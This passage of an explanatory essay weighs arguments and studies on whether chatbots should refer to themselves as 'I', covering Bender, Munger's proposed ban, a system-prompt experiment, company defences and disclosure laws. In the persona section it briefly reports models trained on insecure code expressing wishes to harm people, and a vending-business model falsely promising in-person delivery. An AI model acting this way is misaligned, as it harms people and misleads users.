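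The results support Bender's account of reading but raise a doubt about the case against "I". If most people call a chatbot conscious after four minutes of small talk, and a name, a human emoji and a warmer manner do not make them more likely to, then fluent conversation may be the main reason they do. Removing one pronoun might then change little. The study doesn't establish this, because the researchers don't list the pronoun among the changes they made.

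The study also provides little evidence about situations in which misplaced trust would do the most damage. People have few reasons to rely on a chatbot in a chat about cooking, and four minutes is too short for anyone to become attached to it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for medical or financial advice, emotional support in a crisis, or voice chatbots.

### Describing a system in humanlike terms

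Bender helped run an experiment about how people describe AI systems, but it did not test what a chatbot outputs about itself. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga, Zukerman and Bender wrote a humanizing pitch and a plain one for each of 16 fictional products, including Judy, the program for juries. They showed 954 people pairs of similar products, one in each style, and asked one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more for their own use, and which would give its users better output.

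Humanizing descriptions made no significant difference overall. People chose the product with the humanizing description 51% of the time, both when thinking of themselves and when thinking of users in general.

Some products did show a difference. When thinking of themselves, people chose the humanizing description 56% of the time for recommendation programs and for personal assistants. They preferred the plain description of Judy but the humanizing one of JurisDecide, a rival legal product. They also leaned toward plain descriptions of drones in the first round of the experiment, but not in the second, which used a different kind of humanizing language. Age was the only personal characteristic with a significant effect, mainly because people aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred humanizing descriptions. With so many comparisons, a few of these differences could easily be due to chance.

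The design also makes it hard to measure trust itself. Participants had to choose one product from each pair, so a person who distrusted both counted the same as one who trusted both. Many explained that they had picked the product they distrusted less. One, for example, would rather trust AI to transport goods than to transport people.

These results give little support to the idea that humanizing descriptions generally make people trust a system more. The main argument for Bender and Inie's 2026 vocabulary guide therefore has to be that its wording is more accurate.

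### From a mistaken impression to harm

Bender's claim that people imagine a mind behind fluent text has good support, as long as it doesn't mean that people mistake chatbots for humans. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies that compared people's responses to humans and to equally capable artificial agents, including chatbots, robots and virtual characters. People attributed less capacity for intentional action to the agents and held them less responsible for outcomes, but trusted them about as much as they trusted humans.

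People seem to treat a machine as less answerable than a person without trusting it any less, which matters for Bender's worry about accountability. The studies don't show whether people then hold the company responsible or nobody, and her argument depends on the answer.

The evidence for her claim that "I" strengthens the impression of a mind is much weaker. Cohn and colleagues' experiment, the most direct test of it here, found no overall effect, although it tested the word in only one repeated phrase. Other experiments provide solid evidence that humanlike design in general makes chatbots seem more human, but they changed names, warmth, timing or voice, any of which could have that effect without "I".

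None of these studies links "I" alone to over-reliance or emotional dependence. The medication ratings come closest, but they record what people thought of prewritten answers, and nobody acted on the advice. A proper test would give people the same chatbot for several weeks, with the same warmth, voice and memory, and vary only whether it referred to itself as "I". Researchers could then compare how often each group accepted false answers and how attached each group became.

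## Calls to drop "I" and the designers' replies, 2023 to 2026

Critics asked companies to drop "I" before any experiment had isolated the word's effect. Their reasons differed, so a reply that answers one critic may not answer another.

### Two proposals from 2023

In their 2023 exchange *On AI Anthropomorphism*, Shneiderman opposed humanlike design and Michael Muller, a researcher at IBM, defended some of it. Shneiderman has spent his career studying how people use computers and thinks people do better with tools they control, whereas Bender starts from how people read. Shneiderman's case therefore doesn't depend on whether a language model understands anything, since a system that understood every word could still leave users unsure who had made a decision.

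In May 2023, the political scientist Kevin Munger proposed a law that would bar language models (LLMs) from calling themselves "I" or using "we" for themselves and humans together. He presented it in a keynote speech to computational linguists in Dubrovnik and published it that month as *Ban LLMs Using First-Person Pronouns* (Munger, 2023). If the United States passed such a law, he wrote, Sam Altman could work out how to comply, stop operating ChatGPT in the country, or go to jail.

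One of Munger's reasons is close to Bender's. He argued that people who experience a chatbot as a person are "emotionally defrauded", because they overestimate how much human intention is in the text. He also argued that machine text degrades writing, which he considers a foundation of liberal democracy. This second argument would apply even if no user were fooled. He suggested inventing a deliberately stilted grammar for chatbots, so that their output would look as plainly nonhuman as a page of search results.

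Munger admitted that the list of problems his ban wouldn't solve was "unending". One reader called it cosmetic and doubted that many people would support it, since most seem to want to humanize AI. Another, Jacques Distler, thought it would be trivial to implement but saw little point, because companies had better ways to mark machine-generated text. A chatbot could also satisfy the ban without changing much, for example by saying "This assistant is so sorry for your loss".

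### Writing without "I"

Munger wasn't sure that companies could train a model not to say "I", but they may not need to for programming work. For *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, Miller (2026) wrote seven rules for impersonal output and put them in the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. He gave the model 30 programming tasks, each with a short follow-up message, and ran each task 13 times with the rules and 13 times with no system prompt. He then counted humanlike words and phrases in the output.

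| Rule | Usual wording | Replacement | Count without rules | Count with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No first person | "Let me read the file." | "Reading the file." | 735 | 1 |
| No emotion | "Unfortunately, the test fails." | "The test fails." | 119 | 0 |
| No hedging | "It seems like it might be." | "Unverified." | 116 | 23 |
| No preferences | "It would be better to use a hash map." | the speed of each option | 3 | 1 |
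| No implied memory | "As mentioned earlier" | the fact itself | 4 | 6 |
| No chatty framing | "So the issue is that" | the issue itself | 178 | 2 |
| No pleasantries | "Happy to help" | none | 78 | 0 |

The total fell from 1,233 to 33, and some of the remaining matches were false alarms, such as "earlier" describing the order of steps in code. First-person words made up about 60% of the original total, so banning only those would have left hundreds of other humanlike phrases.

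The rules also cut the average conversation from 528 words to 267. Miller did not check whether the lost text included useful explanations, or test whether programmers who read the plainer output caught more errors. The comparison also lacked a version that only asked for brief answers, which might have removed many of the pleasantries by itself. Still, the experiment shows that a company could remove nearly every "I" from this kind of output with a page of instructions.

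### The Times and Wired articles

Kashmir Hill interviewed people at AI companies for "Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use 'I'?" (*New York Times*, December 2025). Guillaud's *Désanthropomorphiser l'IA* (2026) summarizes the interviews. Shneiderman told Hill that the first person is deceptive and leaves people confused about what they are dealing with and how far to trust it. Critics like him would prefer tools for particular jobs, such as a map application that produces a route without asking why the user is making the trip.

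Amanda Askell, who is responsible for Claude's personality at Anthropic, disagreed, arguing that a tool has no judgment or ethics and so might not object to a mistaken idea or a dangerous request. She wants Claude to be humanlike enough to explain its nature and limits, and to give reasons when it refuses. Laurentia Romaniuk, who works on model behavior at OpenAI, had written on social media about the many hours her team spent on ChatGPT's "EQ", or emotional intelligence.

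Lionel Robert, a professor of information at the University of Michigan, gave Hill another, less flattering explanation. He told her that users' dependence is a problem but "it's good for business", Hindi (2025) reports in *Robert*. A financial motive is a good reason to check the designers' arguments carefully, but it doesn't make those arguments wrong.

In October 2026 Wired published Steven Levy's interview with Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who has studied people's attachments to machines for decades, under the headline "Maybe Chatbots Shouldn't Get to Say 'I' or 'Me'". Turkle objected to the idea of people using chatbots to practice difficult conversations with a boss or a lover. MIT News, under the same headline, quotes her reply that in "the warm soup of total acceptance, talking to chatbots becomes the endgame".

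Two days earlier, Turkle had called the first person "the original sin of chatbots" in an interview with Laine Perfas, *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (2026). "There is no 'I' there," she said, in almost the same words Bender had used in 2024. But Bender worries mainly that people will misjudge what a system can do and who is responsible for it, while Turkle worries that people will give up on each other for something that doesn't care whether you "cook pasta or kill yourself".

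Turkle's own research casts doubt on the idea that the pronoun is the original cause of people's attachment to chatbots. She traces that attachment back to toys such as Tamagotchis and the robot seal PARO, which people loved because they looked after them, even though neither toy could say "I".

### Ease of use

Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior and policy, gave the company's fullest defense of its choices in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (2025). She concedes much of what Bender claims about design, writing that how "alive" a model feels is largely within OpenAI's influence, through the examples and tone it rewards in training. She also distinguishes whether a model is conscious, which she thinks nobody can settle without a clear test, from how conscious it seems, which researchers can study.

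She wants ChatGPT to be warm without appearing to have a self. It can use familiar words such as "think" and "remember", because they help less technical people understand what is happening. It should not have a fictional backstory, romantic interests, a fear of death or a drive to preserve itself, because these would invite confusion and unhealthy dependence.

That is a sensible distinction, but ChatGPT's small talk blurs it. Jang expects the model to answer "How are you doing?" with "I'm doing well", arguing that constant reminders that it is only a language model get "old and distracting". Taken literally, though, "I'm doing well" reports a feeling. "Ready when you are" would be just as friendly without reporting a feeling or reminding the user that the model is only a language model.

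Bender's answer, which she gave WHYY, is that ease of use hides what the system can do. The word "remember," for example, is familiar, and it could encourage the mistake that the Texas professor made about his students' essays.

Defenders of "I" also tend to compare it with unusually clumsy alternatives. When Cooperman raised the subject with ChatGPT, it produced "This language model cannot answer that" as the alternative to "I don't know", and described its own "I" as a "grammatical convenience". After she suggested shorter wordings, its output described them as "more precise". ChatGPT's output supported each side in turn, so it is not evidence for either, but Cooperman's wordings are as short as the ones they replace. "I" is easier in long, personal conversations, which Miller's programming tasks did not include.

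### Users who know it is a machine

If users already know what a chatbot is, its use of "I" doesn't deceive them. Jang points out that many people thank ChatGPT because kindness matters to them, not because they are confused about how it works. A reader who signed as Starling objected to OpenAI's limits on the same ground: "We aren't confused about the nature of these relationships".

Bender answers in her article on LaMDA that knowing how a program works doesn't stop people from imagining a mind behind its text. Jang agrees, writing that even users who are certain AI isn't conscious can become deeply attached to it.

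Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* describes a recent example. In 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, who follows the philosophy of consciousness, asked Claude what it was like to be Claude. The output was a careful first-person paragraph professing uncertainty about whether Claude had an inner life. Dawkins then uploaded a novel he was writing and found Claude's response so perceptive that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!"

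A disclaimer clearly did not protect him. But by his own account, the apparent understanding of his novel was what moved him, and a shrewd critique without the word "I" might have done the same.

### What remains of the persona

A chatbot that stopped saying "I" would still have a name and a friendly manner, and its screen would still suggest a conversation. According to So and colleagues, chatbots borrow their layout from messaging apps, with turn-taking, text that appears as if someone were speaking, and blinking dots that make computation look like reflection. In January 2026 ChatGPT greeted users with "Where should we begin?", while Claude's warning that it was an AI and could make mistakes appeared in the smallest type on the screen.

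This objection is strong against Munger, whose ban covered only pronouns, but weak against Bender, who often wants to remove the conversation too. It still means that she can't expect much from dropping "I" alone.

A narrower rule might achieve more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* advises designers to avoid unnecessary language that implies a human identity, felt emotions or personal opinions, especially when the stakes are high. It does not assume that every first-person phrase has the same effect. Under that rule, a chatbot could still say "I found three results" but not "I love this idea." The rule is close to Jang's position but stricter than OpenAI's practice.

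### Whether a mere tool would behave worse

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), gives a more technical version of Askell's point about the wrench. It describes a chatbot's persona, called the Assistant, as a character drawn from human text. In this account, training on an example of an input and a reply makes the Assistant generally more like the sort of character who would reply that way.

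The best evidence Marks and colleagues cite comes from experiments that trained models to write insecure code. The models then expressed wishes to harm people, which had nothing to do with code. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that slipping flaws into someone's code suggests a malicious character, while supplying them on request suggests an obedient one.

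A character that never says "I" could be cold or evasive. But human text also includes many manuals, encyclopedias and recipes that never use the word and harm nobody. The theory doesn't predict which of these a model would resemble, and none of the experiments just described removed the pronoun.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a statement of values published in January 2026 and used in training, raises a related concern. It warns that training a model only to conform could also make it indifferent, and could leave it with no values to fall back on if it stopped conforming. That is a serious reason to train a model to have good values, but hardly a reason to have it express them in the first person. For example, "That dose is above the recommended maximum" is a better warning than "I'm worried about that dose".

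Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, goes further, saying the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't humanlike, "even if we tried". Miller's results are compatible with this claim, since his rules changed how the output sounded but not necessarily the character behind it. They suggest a company could keep the character and drop "I".

Training on humanlike text also causes errors. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude was asked why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

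Judging from what she says about accountability, Bender would probably answer Askell that the company should issue refusals in its own name, as in Shneiderman's rewritten version. That works for rules a company has thought of in advance, but less well for Askell's harder case, where nobody at the company foresaw the bad idea and the objection has to come from the model's training.

### What "I" could refer to

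Even if a chatbot has no mind, its "I" might still refer to something. The essay *What "I" Means, Technically* begins with a story by the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn bag, then realized he was that shopper. "John Perry is making a mess" describes the same event as "I am making a mess", but only the second thought made him stop. The essay argues that the "I" in "I can help you" similarly marks a position in the conversation, and that this requires no consciousness. It compares the chatbot's "I" to that of an actor playing Hamlet.

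Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, defends chatbots' use of "I" and the view that people really converse with them. He accepts Bender and Koller's distinction between form and meaning, and agrees that fluent output doesn't prove understanding, but he denies that this makes a conversation with a chatbot a simulation. He argues that a computer that multiplies really does calculate. Unlike with a book, when a researcher challenges a chatbot's objection and the chatbot revises it, each contribution has changed the next.

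These arguments show that "there's no 'I' in there" is too hasty, because a first-person pronoun can refer to a program or a character as well as to a mind. People who read "wash me" in the dust on a van understand that "me" is the van, and they aren't misled.

Bender's account of signs suggests an answer, though she doesn't state it directly. The van misleads nobody because readers attribute its words to whoever wrote them, and theatergoers know they are watching a play. A chatbot's sentences have no writer to whom readers could attribute them. On this reading, her objection is less about what "I" refers to than about who is committed to the sentence that follows.

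On that point her opponents largely agree with her. Denis writes that a chatbot's promise need not be a moral commitment and that its apology doesn't necessarily express remorse. *What "I" Means, Technically* argues that commitments bind only when the speaker has something to lose, which a chatbot does not, and proposes three remedies: a record of what the chatbot has asserted and promised, a handoff to a person when money or safety is at stake, and a visible way to complain. If a company honored that record, users could at least hold someone to what its chatbot said as "I."

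### Uncertain moral status

Some designers also worry that a chatbot could mislead people by denying that it has a self. Under OpenAI's guidelines, according to Jang, its models should acknowledge that consciousness is a complex question, although in 2025 they often just answered "no". Anthropic's constitution treats Claude's moral status as uncertain. If the companies are right to be unsure, a flat denial could be misleading.

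Bender would reject the premise, but her case doesn't depend on that, because leaving out "I" is not the same as denying a self. Recipes leave out the word without implying anything about consciousness. The objection does apply to Miller's system prompt, which tells the model that it has no identity, preferences or feelings and that "nothing else exists" beyond the text in front of it. Miller concedes that this last phrase is a simplification. A company could use the prompt's rules about wording without including those claims.

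A chatbot needs some answer when a user asks directly whether it has experiences. It could say, "Researchers disagree about whether a system like this could have experiences," which describes the dispute accurately without a first-person pronoun.

### Alternatives to the chat persona

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing much of the conversation with controls. Users could move sliders, edit rules, fill in structured queries or run simulations, and see how the output changes. Someone planning a budget could move a slider to raise the rent and see the effect on savings, whereas a chatbot would give a single confident paragraph. Two existing products do part of this. Google's NotebookLM works from documents the user uploads and cites them in its answers, and Anthropic's Claude Design lets people edit a generated design directly.

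Ghosh and colleagues would keep chat as an extra option, and acknowledge that it helps some people with disabilities, language learners and those who struggle with ordinary interfaces. This is better than removing chat everywhere, because sliders suit problems with known quantities, while someone who can't yet define their problem may need to describe it in their own words.

So and colleagues want interfaces that remind people what they are using. A chatbot could appear as a fire or a generator, with figures for the energy it consumes. TalkTuner, an existing interface, displays what the model has inferred about the user. The researchers also suggest exaggerating the human act until it becomes uncomfortable, as with an assistant that behaves like a company employee and claps loudly after every message. Another existing design is a physical parrot that sits on the user's shoulder and talks.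 Its makers based it on Bender's phrase "stochastic parrot".

The clapping employee would make its point once and then drive people away. These designs are intended as provocations, and their creators, So and colleagues, have yet to test them on users. Ghosh and colleagues describe more practical controls, but they too call for research on whether such designs work.

### Laws and bills

The best-known chatbot laws require disclosure but don't forbid a chatbot to call itself "I". Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to remind users known to be minors at least every three hours.

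Most participants in Google's study called the chatbot conscious even though they knew it was a chatbot, so laws that require telling users this do little about Bender's complaint.

A Tennessee bill, SB 1493, went much further. As introduced in December 2025, it would have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI to simulate a human being, including in appearance, voice or other mannerisms. A court would have to decide whether saying "I" is a human mannerism. Munger's rule would be far easier to enforce, but it would not cover a chatbot's name, voice or expressions of sympathy. One of his readers suggested that the Federal Trade Commission treat a chatbot's "I" as consumer fraud, which would need no new statute. The agency would probably have to show that the word misleads people, and the experiments so far have not shown that.
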